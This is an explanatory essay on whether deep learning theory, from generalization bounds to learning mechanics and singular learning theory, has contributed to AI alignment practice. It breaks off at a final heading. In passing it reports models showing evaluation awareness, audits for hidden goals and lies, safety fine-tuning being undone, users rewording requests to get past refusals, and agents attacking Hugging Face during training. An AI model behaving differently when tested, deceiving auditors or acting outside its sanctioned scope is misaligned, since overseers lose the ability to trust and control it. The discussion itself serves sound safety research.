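# What deep learning theory has contributed to AI alignment and safety practice

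## What counts as theory, as safety practice and as influence

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers set up a training process that produces a network's behaviour, rather than programming that behaviour directly. Deep learning theory is the attempt to explain this process mathematically, by deriving from stated assumptions how a network will train and how it will behave afterwards. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A large part of it is alignment, the effort to make those systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

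Because training produces an AI system's behaviour, many researchers have expected a theory of training to help make AI systems safe. They disagree about whether it has. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because researchers define "theory" differently and have different standards for what counts as influence.

### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients of training. The architecture fixes the form of the function. The data supply examples. The task supplies the loss, a number that measures the model's error on those examples. The learning rule,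 usually some version of gradient descent, changes the weights so that the loss falls:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, and ∇L for the gradient, which gives for each weight how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. A computer repeats this update many thousands of times. As Simon and colleagues point out, anyone running the procedure can record every weight and every gradient. The procedure is hard to understand because of the number of parts and the way they interact.

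Developers train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and skill. In post-training, developers adjust the same weights using examples of good answers, ratings from people or other models, and tasks whose results a program can check. This turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests.

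None of this guarantees good behaviour on inputs outside the training data. The loss measures error only on the examples that developers supply, and many settings of the weights can give the same low loss. Experimenters found in 2016 that ordinary networks can fit even random labels, which contain no pattern to carry over to new cases. *Quick Paper Review* (2026), a critical online review of Simon and colleagues' paper, cites the finding as a classic. A subtler case matters more for safety. Suppose human raters reward answers that they judge correct. A model that tells the truth and a model that tells raters what they will believe earn the same reward wherever the raters know the truth. Their answers differ only on questions the raters would get wrong. The training data do not determine which model a developer gets, so the outcome depends on the training process's inductive bias, its tendency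 to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. A theory that could predict inductive bias in large models would therefore bear directly on safety, and this is the source of much of the hope for theory.

### Theory, experiment and the study of trained networks

Mathematical theory is the narrowest of the relevant kinds of work. Deep linear networks are a good specimen. A theorist strips out the nonlinear steps, so that the network only multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, and can then often solve the training process exactly. Andrew Saxe and colleagues did this in 2014, for convenient starting weights and standardised inputs. The smallest case has two weights, a and b, and must learn to multiply its input by a target strength s. The loss is ½(s − ab)². If the two weights start out equal and the steps are very small, the product u = ab obeys

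du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow while u is tiny, then fast, and it stops when u reaches s. Starting from u = 0.01, a component of strength 4 gets halfway to its target at time 0.75, and a component of strength 1 gets halfway at time 2.3. Under Saxe's assumptions, the full network behaves like many such pairs side by side, so it learns the strong components of a task before the weak ones, each in a fairly sudden step. Linear networks aren't used in practice, so the result's usefulness depends on whether ordinary networks behave similarly. Simon and colleagues cite several experiments in which ordinary networks do learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

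The empirical science of deep learning starts from measurement. In experiments published in 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three architectures on a standard set of small images at various learning rates and tracked the sharpness of the loss, which is its curvature in the direction where it curves most. Sharpness rose until it reached about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovered there. On a simple bowl-shaped loss with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ. Once λ passes 2/η, that factor exceeds one in size, so the weights should move further from the bottom with each step. Real networks stay near this threshold without diverging. This regularity was useful knowledge even before Alex Damian and colleagues derived an account of why the sharpness stays there. According to Simon and colleagues, there is still no quantitative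 explanation for why sharpness rises to that level in realistic networks.

Mechanistic interpretability studies a trained network to find the parts that produce its behaviour. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues showed how a unit that responds to cars in an image classifier draws on units in the preceding layer that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels, with weights that favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Such work explains what a particular network computes. It relies heavily on human judgement about what a unit "means", and Simon and colleagues describe the field as still largely qualitative.

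They compare mathematical theory to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. The comparison is useful, but it also shows that theory is far from addressing most safety questions, which are about the psychology. *Quick Paper Review* argues that the theory Simon and colleagues propose would not even try to recover the algorithm that any particular network has learned, let alone serve as a rigorous tool for auditing that network.

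Other writers draw the boundaries of theory more loosely. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and mechanisms of language models, covers both proven bounds on generalization and "data mixing laws", which are formulas that predict a model's loss from the proportions of different kinds of text in its training data. Researchers fit the constants in these formulas to small training runs. Despite their mathematical form, the formulas belong to empirical science until someone derives them.

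One well-known result, on superposition, is hard to classify. Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, studied it in toy models, training tiny networks to compress invented, rarely active features into too few dimensions and then reconstruct them. Theorists simplify problems in this way, but most of the findings came from training the networks and observing the results, and the purpose was interpretability. The work encouraged others to develop sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many rarely active components in the hope that each will have a readable meaning.

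Whether this result counts as theory affects how much theory appears to have contributed. In a reply beneath *Quick Paper Review*, its author judges the toy models arguably more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one frontier laboratory uses variants of sparse autoencoders in production. That comparison assumes the toy models are not theory. A physicist, for whom solving a simplified model is ordinary theoretical work, could cite the same fact as theory's best success. A stricter usage is more informative because it counts what was derived about the toy models as theory and what was learned by training them as experiment.

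### Safety practice in 2026

Safety practice is what developers, evaluators and safety researchers do to make AI systems safe or to check that they are. Much of it is post-training. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) calls the alignment of the model itself "the primary lever" against misaligned behaviour. Before release, developers run capability evaluations, which test what a model could do if misused or acting on its own initiative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Alignment evaluations test what a model tends to do. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes an automated assessment for deception and cooperation with misuse. Developers also monitor models after release; OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use outside the company. Some teams audit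 model internals, searching a trained network for signs of a hidden goal or a lie that its outputs do not reveal. A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a given system is acceptably safe in a given use. Developers now need to safeguard training itself as well. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face, and used the time to tighten isolation and network controls and to strengthen alignment training.

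All of these activities depend on generalizing from cases that people have examined to cases they haven't. OpenAI's system card for Astra discusses what its alignment evaluations can show about generalization and how evaluation awareness limits them. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it makes generalizing from test results less reliable because the model may behave differently when it believes the situation is real. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), relays OpenAI's finding that the newer model shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra did.

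Mowshowitz describes a related problem with thresholds in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data on biological risk and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed the threshold, without making clear what score would have counted as crossing it. He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. Still, in both examples people currently rely on experienced judgement where a dependable theory of generalization could help.

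### Four levels of influence and the counterfactual test

A result about deep learning transfers to safety when it changes what safety researchers believe or do. This change can happen at four levels, and each level needs its own evidence.

A theoretical result may change beliefs. Someone who learns that networks can fit random labels stops treating low training loss as a sign of understanding. A result may also change research agendas, as when a group of interpretability researchers built a programme around singular learning theory, a mathematical account of the geometry of the loss. It may supply research tools. Simon and colleagues credit theory with methods of data attribution, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output. Finally, it may alter the procedures that developers use on deployed models. This is the level that affects the public, and it has the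 fewest claimed examples. The use of sparse autoencoders in production may be one, although *Quick Paper Review* names neither the laboratory nor the purpose.

A result can also change engineering without affecting safety. The usual example is maximal update parameterization, or μP, a set of rules for scaling settings such as the learning rate with the width of a network. The rules let engineers tune a small model and carry the settings over to a large one, which makes training cheaper and more predictable. Simon and colleagues present μP as one of theory's clearest practical successes, but it has no particular tendency to make the trained model honest or controllable.

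μP also shows why use alone does not establish influence. The further question is counterfactual: would researchers have done the same without the result? *Quick Paper Review* argues that in this case they could have, since engineers can find the scaling rules by experiment or work them out from a simple toy model. This is a fair challenge, but it proves less than it seems to. By the reviewer's own recollection, the toy derivation appears in the papers of Greg Yang, the theorist behind the heavy mathematics, so it is weak evidence that people with no interest in theory would have got there. Almost any discovery would have come from someone else eventually. A sensible version of the test therefore asks about timing and confidence too, and gives a result credit if people acted sooner because of it, or on better grounds.

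An invented case shows how a famous result can fail even this milder test. Suppose a mathematician proves that two-layer networks rely less on misleading cues when their training examples are more varied, and four hundred safety papers cite the theorem within three years. In one of those papers, a team trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests and gives the theorem as its reason for expanding the training set from one phrasing of each request to fifty. But the team began adding phrasings months before any member had read the proof, because users kept getting past the refusals by rewording their requests. It chose fifty after trying ten, fifty and two hundred and seeing no gain beyond fifty. The theorem concerns much simpler networks and has no bearing on that number. The team would have released the same chatbot on the same day without it.

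So the theorem had no influence on procedures, however often it was cited. It may have made the team more confident that the fix would hold for untested rewordings, which would count as influence on beliefs if that confidence was warranted. It would have influenced procedures if it had implied that variety does harm past a certain point and the team had stopped there without running the larger trial.

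People who apply such standards to the record reach three conclusions. Sceptics hold that deep learning theory has given safety almost nothing, and that its one clear practical success is outside safety. Simon and colleagues answer that the theory is still emerging and could help people understand powerful systems clearly enough to oversee and control them. Others credit experiments and interpretability research for the progress so far, and say that mathematical explanations of the findings mostly came afterwards.

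## The case that theory has contributed almost nothing

In April 2026 the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan published the essay *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. He admits that the title exaggerates, and he uses "deep learning theory" more narrowly than it suggests. He says that around 2016 the phrase meant the single project of extending statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from samples, to explain how neural networks behave in practice, and that this project failed. In *Quick Paper Review*, he adds that the theory that replaced it has mostly explained what experimenters already knew. If both claims are right, safety researchers have had very little theory to use.

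### Generalization bounds and VC dimension

The older project aimed at guarantees called generalization bounds, which have this form:

test error ≤ training error + complexity term

Test error is the share of new examples, from the same source as the training data, that the model gets wrong. The complexity term grows with the variety of functions the learner could have produced and shrinks as the number of training examples grows. A rule with one adjustable number that fits 10,000 examples has probably caught a real pattern, whereas a rule flexible enough to fit any labels on those examples would have fitted them whether or not a pattern existed.

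The classic measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points to which a class of functions can give every possible combination of yes-or-no labels. Rules of the form "yes if x is greater than t" have a VC dimension of 1, because some choice of t gives a single point either label, but no choice of t gives "yes" to the smaller of two points and "no" to the larger. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the complexity term for VC dimension V and m examples is about √(V/m). For the threshold rule and 10,000 examples, this is 0.01, so a rule that fits the training data perfectly should make mistakes on roughly 1% of new cases at most.

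The same arithmetic breaks down for neural networks. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, give the term for a standard network of depth d and width h as roughly dh/√m. One of their own networks had depth 5 and width 1,024, which makes about four million weights. They trained it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. For the full collection the term is

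5 × 1,024 / √60,000 ≈ 21

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so an upper limit of 21 gives no information. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. Bringing the term down to 0.1 would take about 2.6 billion images.

A vacuous bound is still true, since it is compatible with both success and failure. Chan makes a stronger claim, that if the VC results were tight, no network with even 100,000 weights should do anything useful on new data. That would follow only for worst-case data. VC theory covers every possible source of examples, including sources with no pattern to find, and photographs and sentences are much easier to learn from. But the bound does not distinguish these easier sources from the ones with no pattern.

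Even a tight bound of this type would have been of limited use to safety researchers. It holds only if new cases come from the same source as the training data, but people trying to defeat a chatbot's safeguards don't pick their requests at random. It also limits only the average error, and a chatbot that answers 99.99% of requests properly has a low average error even if it helps build a weapon in the rest.

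### Networks that fit random labels

By the mid-2010s theorists hoped to show that networks are simple in some sense that counting weights misses. The experiment that upset this hope needed almost no mathematics. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers twice, once with the true labels and once with labels assigned at random. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in 10 classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. They left the training settings unchanged between the two runs. These are their results without regularization, the devices that engineers add to discourage a network from memorizing:

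| Images | Labels | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The networks surprisingly fit the random labels in training, though their accuracy on new images was necessarily no better than guessing. A reader asked Chan what the experiment would have shown if VC dimension had been the right idea. He answered that the networks would have failed to fit random labels, or would have needed something like 100 times as many steps as with correct labels. By his reading of the results, they needed between 1.5 and 3.5 times as many.

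A complexity measure that depends only on the architecture and the training procedure must have the same value for both CIFAR-10 runs, because they shared both. In the random-label run, training and test accuracy differed by 90 percentage points, so a valid bound based on that measure has to allow for a gap that large in either run. Such a bound cannot explain why the gap in the true-label run was only 14 points.

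The argument rules out VC dimension and two alternatives, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random labels. The experiment comes close to measuring this directly, so the complexity must be near its maximum of 1. Uniform stability measures how much replacing one training example can change the result. It doesn't depend on whether the labels are real, so it is the same for both runs.

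Regularization did not explain why the networks generalized. Turning it all off lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 89.05% to 85.75%. The drop on ImageNet was larger, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but the network could still fit 91% of the random ImageNet labels with two common regularizers on. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 as they prepared it, that is 102,352 weights, and the CIFAR-10 network they tested had 1,649,402.

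A reader who commented on Chan's essay doubts that this ruled anything out. A standard 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David already covered two methods that avoid the problem. In nonuniform learning, a theorist sorts the possible functions into classes of increasing complexity before seeing the data, and gives each class its own bound. A network trained on true labels may then fall in a simple class with a small complexity term, while one trained on random labels falls in a complex class. PAC-Bayes methods start with a probability distribution over networks, fixed in advance. Their complexity term grows with the distance between that distribution and the one that describes the networks after training.

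The reader's logic is right, because the experiment rules out only measures that ignore the labels. But someone still had to find a measure under which ordinary trained networks count as simple, and Zhang and colleagues had evidence against an obvious candidate, the overall size of the weights. When they fitted a simpler kind of model to MNIST, preprocessing the images halved the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% but raised the size of the weights from about 220 to 390.

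### Why uniform convergence fails

Theorists immediately took up the search with new bounds based on properties of the individual trained network: how far its weights had moved from their starting values, how much each layer could stretch its input, and the margin by which it classified the training examples. Nagarajan and Kolter found that none of these bounds met every requirement for an explanation. The bounds that applied to the original network were very large, while the numerically small ones applied to altered networks, for instance ones that had been compressed or had randomness added to their weights.

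They then tested whether the bounds shrink with more training data, which others had largely overlooked. A bound that explains generalization should shrink, as the true error does. They trained the MNIST network on datasets of various sizes, each time until it classified 99% of the training images by a fixed margin. Test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, where m is the number of images, but the leading bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. At those rates, sixteen times as much data cuts the error by a factor of 3.3 and raises the bounds by a factor of at least 6.6. The bounds rose because the weights moved further from their starting values as the dataset grew. This rise is not universal, since the bounds behaved better when each training step used a larger batch of examples, but it happened under ordinary training settings.

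Nagarajan and Kolter blamed the technique behind all these bounds, uniform convergence. To use it, a theorist proves that for nearly all datasets, the error on the dataset is close to the test error for every function in some class at once. The guarantee then covers whichever function training produces. A smaller class gives a tighter bound, so they considered the smallest class possible, containing only the functions that training produces on data from a given source, and proved that uniform convergence can fail even then.

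Their simplest example is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which reveal its label of +1 or −1, and a great many noise coordinates, which are random and irrelevant. Training consists of adding up all the examples, each multiplied by its label. Suppose there are 100 examples and 102,400 noise coordinates, figures chosen here to make the sums easy. Count a score as positive when the classifier gives the right label. With the scaling in the paper, the scores come out like this:

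new example: 4 ± 1

training example: 4 + 32 = 36

training example with its noise reversed: 4 − 32 = −28

The signal contributes 4 in every case. On a new example, the noise is unrelated to the noise the classifier stored, so it contributes a random amount of typical size 1, and the classifier is wrong on about three new examples in 100,000. On a training example, the stored sum includes that example's own noise, which contributes 32 when multiplied by itself. Reversing the sign of the example's noise changes this contribution to −32, which outweighs the signal, so the classifier mislabels every example in the reversed dataset.

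Reversed datasets are exactly as probable as ordinary ones because the noise is symmetric around zero. A theorist using uniform convergence can ignore a small share of unlucky datasets, at most a quarter in this theorem, but they must be the same datasets for every classifier. Even after a quarter are ignored, at least half of all datasets remain along with their reversals. The bound must therefore cover a classifier with almost zero test error but 100% error on one of the remaining datasets. It can't be smaller than about 99.99%, even though the classifier generalizes almost perfectly.

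The newer bounds depend on the data through the trained network and give each network its own value, but they have the same problem, because each classifier's value must still cover its failure on its own reversed dataset. A companion post on the blog of Kolter's research group (Locus Lab, 2019) discusses a more radical remedy, in which a theorist chooses the class of functions after seeing the training set. This would help only if that class excluded every function that fails badly on that set.

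A linear classifier is very different from a deep network, so Nagarajan and Kolter repeated the exercise with a two-layer network 100,000 units wide. They trained it to tell apart points on two nested spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Test error fell steadily as they added data. They then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and switched its label, which again produced a dataset as probable as the original. The network misclassified every point in the new dataset, even with 60,000 points. Near each training point, the boundary between the classes bulged so far that both spheres fell on the same side of it, while elsewhere it mostly ran between them. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn functions that are simple at large scale and complicated close to the training data.

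The proof applies only to two-sided bounds, which penalize a dataset error far above the test error as much as one far below it. In these examples, the dataset error is far above the test error, which is harmless. Locus Lab concedes that a one-sided bound would work, but all existing methods, including PAC-Bayes, use two-sided bounds. Explicit regularization might also make the method work. The proof does not contradict the older theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, that theorem is about learning problems in general, whereas the proof is about one training algorithm on one source of data.

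The spheres matter for safety whether or not any proof technique survives. A network with a very low test error failed on 60,000 inputs in a row, none of which would look unusual by itself, so good average performance is compatible with systematic failure on a set constructed to expose it. This is also a negative contribution from theory, because the linear proof shows which kind of guarantee evaluators shouldn't wait for. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, Chan softens his view of some work on very wide networks but still calls the two papers "genuinely damning" for the older approaches.

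### The charge against newer theory

Most theorists today would accept that verdict and say they are doing something else. Simon and colleagues' programme, which they call learning mechanics, aims to predict coarse, average features of training, and worst-case guarantees play little part in it. Chan answers in *Quick Paper Review* that the main use of learning mechanics has been to produce more learning mechanics, and that it "retrodicts" known facts, deriving them after experimenters have found them. He makes an exception for rules for scaling training settings, such as μP. He also reports that engineers he has talked to have not found this kind of academic theory useful for large language models.

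Retrodiction has some value because a derivation can show when a regularity should hold and when it should break. But it is weaker evidence than prediction, because a theorist who knows the answer can adjust the assumptions until they produce it. Safety decisions often concern models that nobody has trained yet, and for those only prediction helps. Chan's report about engineers is harder to weigh because he gives no names or numbers, and engineers may use a result without knowing that it came from theory.

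Sophisticated theories of the learning process have had great trouble connecting to frontier models. A reader of the review considered this a discovery in itself, because it suggests that the important complexity lies in the data. Chan replied that the random-label experiment had already shown in 2016 that a theory of generalization must refer to the data. He doubted that the insights the reader listed had required the new mathematics, and he asked why a theory of data would be any more useful. He also pointed out that the learner must matter too, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data.

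Some sceptics within AI safety argue from the history of engineering. Steam engines were at work more than a century before thermodynamics began in 1824. These sceptics think deep learning is at a similar stage, and that many of its regularities are so fragile that theories built on them are even more fragile. Computer vision is a cautionary example. In the 1980s many able researchers treated it as applied mathematics, especially geometry, but networks trained on large collections of images later overtook most of their methods at recognizing objects. The comparison with steam engines is fair up to a point, but thermodynamics did eventually guide engine design. The comparison therefore gives a reason to expect theory to arrive late, which is a problem mainly for people who need safety results soon.

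Chan writes in *Quick Paper Review* that, with the exception of "maybe 3-4 research groups", independent AI safety organisations have long since given up on a theory of deep learning. This is one insider's impression, and he cites no survey. Some safety researchers, disappointed with the classical theory, have turned to different mathematics. Jesse Hoogland began writing about the field's failings during an alignment training programme in the winter of 2022. In his sequence *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, he argues that classical learning theory has the wrong assumptions, limits, metrics and objectives, and concludes that a useful theory will probably build on singular learning theory.

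The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob objects to the standard used to judge theory. In a comment on Chan's essay, he imagines people before the Second World War who fear that the sun will destroy the earth. They have an exact solution for hydrogen, some rough rules for hot bodies, and theories that hold only in certain limits. None of this explains the sun even approximately. But physicists eventually developed these fragments into a theory that did explain stars, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they were on the wrong track. Vaintrob regards VC dimension as largely defunct and doesn't see why its failure should count against later approaches.

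Chan replies that physicists of that era knew a great deal about the sun. By the 1920s they had worked out its composition from its light. They also knew that four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7% more than one helium nucleus, and Arthur Eddington had proposed this difference as the source of the sun's energy. Chan compares deep learning's scaling laws to the statistical patterns astronomers had found among stars, but he sees only rudimentary counterparts to knowing what the sun is made of or how it produces heat. He finds a closer parallel in Lord Kelvin, who calculated in the nineteenth century that the sun was about 20 million years old, when evidence from biology pointed to a far greater age. More work with the physics Kelvin had would not have closed the gap, because it lacked radioactivity and relativity.

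Vaintrob accepted the corrections to his history, but they don't undermine his main point that a partial theory can be on the right track long before it explains what people care about. Kelvin's theory was partial too, though, and it was stuck. The difference is whether there is a new idea, and Chan makes that his test. He wants anyone who claims that a theory explains large parts of deep learning to name an insight that learning theory lacked before 2019, or else to produce interesting experimental results. He thinks singular learning theory and a few other programmes offer such an insight. He also says that the world should invest much more in theory research than it does.

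## The case that theory is a young science that safety needs

Defenders of deep learning theory claim that it has begun to help the people who build and check AI systems, and that safety will eventually depend on it. Only a track record can support the first claim. The second rests on an argument about future systems, and it could be true even if Chan is right about everything theory has done so far.

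### Learning mechanics

Simon and thirteen colleagues argue that a science is forming around how weights move during training. They call it "learning mechanics", by analogy with the branch of physics that studies how forces move objects through space. In training, gradients push the weights, which tend to settle where the loss is low. They say the science should start from the training procedure, make numerical predictions that experimenters can check, state where it stops applying, and leave out most details. One of its stated goals is to provide rigorous foundations for AI safety work.

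The group offers five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

- Some simplified networks have exact solutions.
- Very large networks can be easier to describe than small ones, much as a roomful of gas is easier to describe than a hundred separate molecules.
- Aggregate quantities such as the loss often follow simple formulas.
- Theorists have worked out how some training settings should change when others do.
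- Networks that differ in design or data often end up alike.

The two-weight network described earlier shows how a result can carry over from a toy model to ordinary networks. Its loss is ½(s − ab)², and when the steps are very small its weights obey

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Multiplying the first equation by 2a and the second by 2b gives the same right-hand side, 2ab(s − ab). So a² and b² change at the same rate, and a² − b² keeps its starting value throughout training. Theorists later traced this conservation, which had seemed peculiar to linear networks, to a symmetry in which doubling a and halving b leaves the network's output unchanged. Many practical networks have a similar symmetry because they use units that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it also leaves the output unchanged,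 so these networks have conserved quantities too. Ordinary training uses larger steps and random batches of examples, which break the conservation slightly and in predictable ways.

Work on training settings is closer to engineering. The batch size is the number of examples used to estimate each gradient. Two steps that each use 100 examples move the weights about as far as one step of twice the size that uses 200, so an engineer who doubles the batch size can usually double the learning rate and halve the number of steps. Theorists explained this rule with a continuous model of training. For adaptive methods, which adjust the step for each weight separately, they argued that the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size. The derivation is useful because it shows where the simple rule stops working.

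Different networks seem to end up alike in some ways, but the evidence is unsettled. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations also become more similar to those of vision models. If this held generally, safety researchers could apply what they learned from one model to the next instead of starting again. But Simon and colleagues cite recent work in which the apparent convergence depended heavily on how the researchers measured similarity.

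These results are good evidence that a theory is possible, but much weaker evidence about whether it helps anyone yet. The group concedes that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning".

### Local theories and the safety rationale

Simon and colleagues reply that a theory can be useful without explaining a whole language model. Their examples are "local theories" of small pieces of deep learning: scaling laws, rules such as μP for setting up large models, some newer learning rules, and data attribution methods based on the neural tangent kernel, a simplified description of training.

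Scaling laws are a doubtful entry on this list, because researchers fit them to measurements and cannot yet derive their constants for realistic models. Simon openly defines theory broadly. In Imbue's *learning mechanics*, an interview released with the paper, he describes the measurements that scaling teams make inside large laboratories as an early version of theory. (Imbue, an AI company, funds his research.) Counting such measurements makes theory's record look much better, but experiment deserves at least part of the credit.

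Data attribution is the example most relevant to safety. A team whose chatbot encouraged a user to self-harm could use it to look for the training examples responsible. The other local theories, including μP, mainly make training cheaper or more effective, not safer. So the list is evidence that theory has helped deep learning, but only slight evidence that it has helped safety.

The group's safety rationale is mostly about the future. They expect governments will need to regulate AI in some form, and they think it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. A theory could identify the quantities that matter. An inspector can set a maximum pressure for a boiler because pressure is measurable and directly affects whether the boiler will burst. AI regulators can measure the computation used to train a model, but this is a much poorer guide to what the model will do.

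Simon and colleagues also hope to give interpretability a firmer theoretical basis. Interpretability researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, that it is active on only a few inputs, and that the mechanisms using it occupy identifiable parts of the network. Suppose an auditor searches a model for a hidden goal with a tool that relies on these assumptions. If the model represents the goal in some other way, the search may miss it and the auditor may wrongly clear the model. With a theory that showed when training produces features of the expected kind, the auditor could judge how much to trust a negative result. No such theory exists yet. The group lists a formal definition of "feature" among ten open problems that it expects theorists to solve in the next decade.

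Even a complete learning mechanics would not reveal a particular model's goals. Simon and colleagues say it would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. Nobody can write down a formula for distinguishing dogs from cats by their pixels, and deception is no easier to define. The group leaves such questions to interpretability, with support from theory.

Proponents of deep learning theory answer the charge that decades of effort have failed by saying that the systems worth explaining are new. Some phenomena, including the apparent convergence of representations, became visible only as models grew over the past few years. They add that experiments are quick and cheap by the standards of other sciences, that the field has attracted physicists and neuroscientists, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. In *Quick Paper Review*, Chan accepts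 that deep learning's success is recent and the total effort still small. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a theory is impossible, but it doesn't show that one will arrive in time to help. Simon told Imbue that he hopes and believes the separate areas of progress will join into something like a comprehensive theory in the next decade or so.

Simon and colleagues consider the objection that AI systems might work out the theory before people do. They think that human experts will stay involved in the important breakthroughs, and that people will need a theory they can follow to oversee AI. Chan finds this their weakest answer, largely because he doubts that present theory is useful. But the point about oversight doesn't depend on that. People have to understand AI systems well enough to check them, unless they are willing to leave the checking to AI.

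### From data to behaviour

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes the most explicit argument that alignment needs theory. Developers align a model by choosing its training data. The data shape the structures that form inside the model, and those structures determine how it behaves in new situations. The paper concludes that developers need to understand how data shape structure and how structure determines behaviour before they can align powerful models reliably. Several of its authors work at Timaeus, a research organisation that pursues the kind of theory they recommend.

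Hoogland defends the premise about data in his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), arguing that every alignment technique in practical use is an ordinary deep learning technique with different data. Safety fine-tuning, for instance, uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but on examples of good conduct. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward, teaches mathematics when a program checks the answers and agreeable manners when people rate the responses.

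This premise describes alignment training well only if "data" includes rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model's own actions generate the examples it learns from, so developers control those examples only indirectly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this as a further challenge for any theory of the kind they want. The challenge is serious, since they also expect reinforcement learning to be central to future models. The premise also leaves out safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring and network isolation, which can limit damage even when alignment training fails.

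To support the link from data to structure, Hoogland points out that one architecture trained on different datasets gives completely different models, whereas different architectures trained on the same data often learn similar representations. This is good evidence that data have a strong influence. But he also says that two models can reach the same loss on the same data in different ways, so the data don't fully determine the structure. That weakens the premise but strengthens the case for theory, because developers would have less need to understand the training process if their choice of data determined the structure completely.

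The link from structure to behaviour is harder to assess because "structure" is ambiguous. The premise is trivially true if structure means all the weights and their connections, since these determine the model's response to every input, but it is a substantial and still unproven claim if structure means algorithms that a person could recognise. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect that networks will often behave like collections of partial programs and rules of thumb. They also say that researchers still need a mathematical account of how the structures found so far relate to generalization. An auditor might fully understand a model's recognisable algorithms and still miss a rule of thumb that causes an accident.

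This work is urgent only if ordinary testing can miss badly aligned models. The paper argues that it can, because two models can behave identically in every test and differently after release. It adds that even data which specify the right behaviour perfectly may fail to produce it. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a simpler rule that is right in most cases may be easier to learn. The paper bases this partly on singular learning theory, in which an idealized learner can prefer a simpler and less accurate solution until it has seen enough data. This bias towards simplicity may be a hazard for alignment, although Daniel Kunin, one of Simon's co-authors, told Imbue that it is essential to why deep learning works so well.

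The weakest step is the conclusion that alignment requires a deep theory of this process. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that fine-tuning and human feedback have been surprisingly effective at turning text predictors into assistants, but reply that other researchers have easily undone safety fine-tuning, which suggests that it makes only shallow changes. That is a good reason to distrust current methods, but better experiments might be enough to improve them. The need for theory depends on whether evidence from current models will stop being a good guide to future ones.

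The online essay *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* recommends looking for general principles of how neural networks learn. A "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which AI capabilities jump and existing alignment methods stop working. The author is fairly optimistic about trial and error but wants insurance in case it fails. The essay proposes assuming that future systems will be neural networks, as a middle ground between two other assumptions. Research that assumes they will resemble the language models of 2023 may go out of date, and assuming only that they will be agents of some kind would give researchers too little to work with.

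One candidate principle is that networks acquire many separate skills, the most useful first. If so, a late leap caused by some compact "core of intelligence" is unlikely, because a network would have learned something so useful and small early in training. The author admits that such findings are still only plausible hypotheses. A commenter questions the middle assumption, since advanced AI systems might design successors that work quite differently. The essay recommends an empirical science, so a reader could accept all of it and still see no special need for mathematical derivations.

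Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that the understanding safety needs may be unattainable. They are encouraged that scientists have overcome apparently impossible barriers before. But if safety needs a theory and nobody can produce one, the sensible response is to limit what developers build and deploy.

### Steam boilers and thermodynamics

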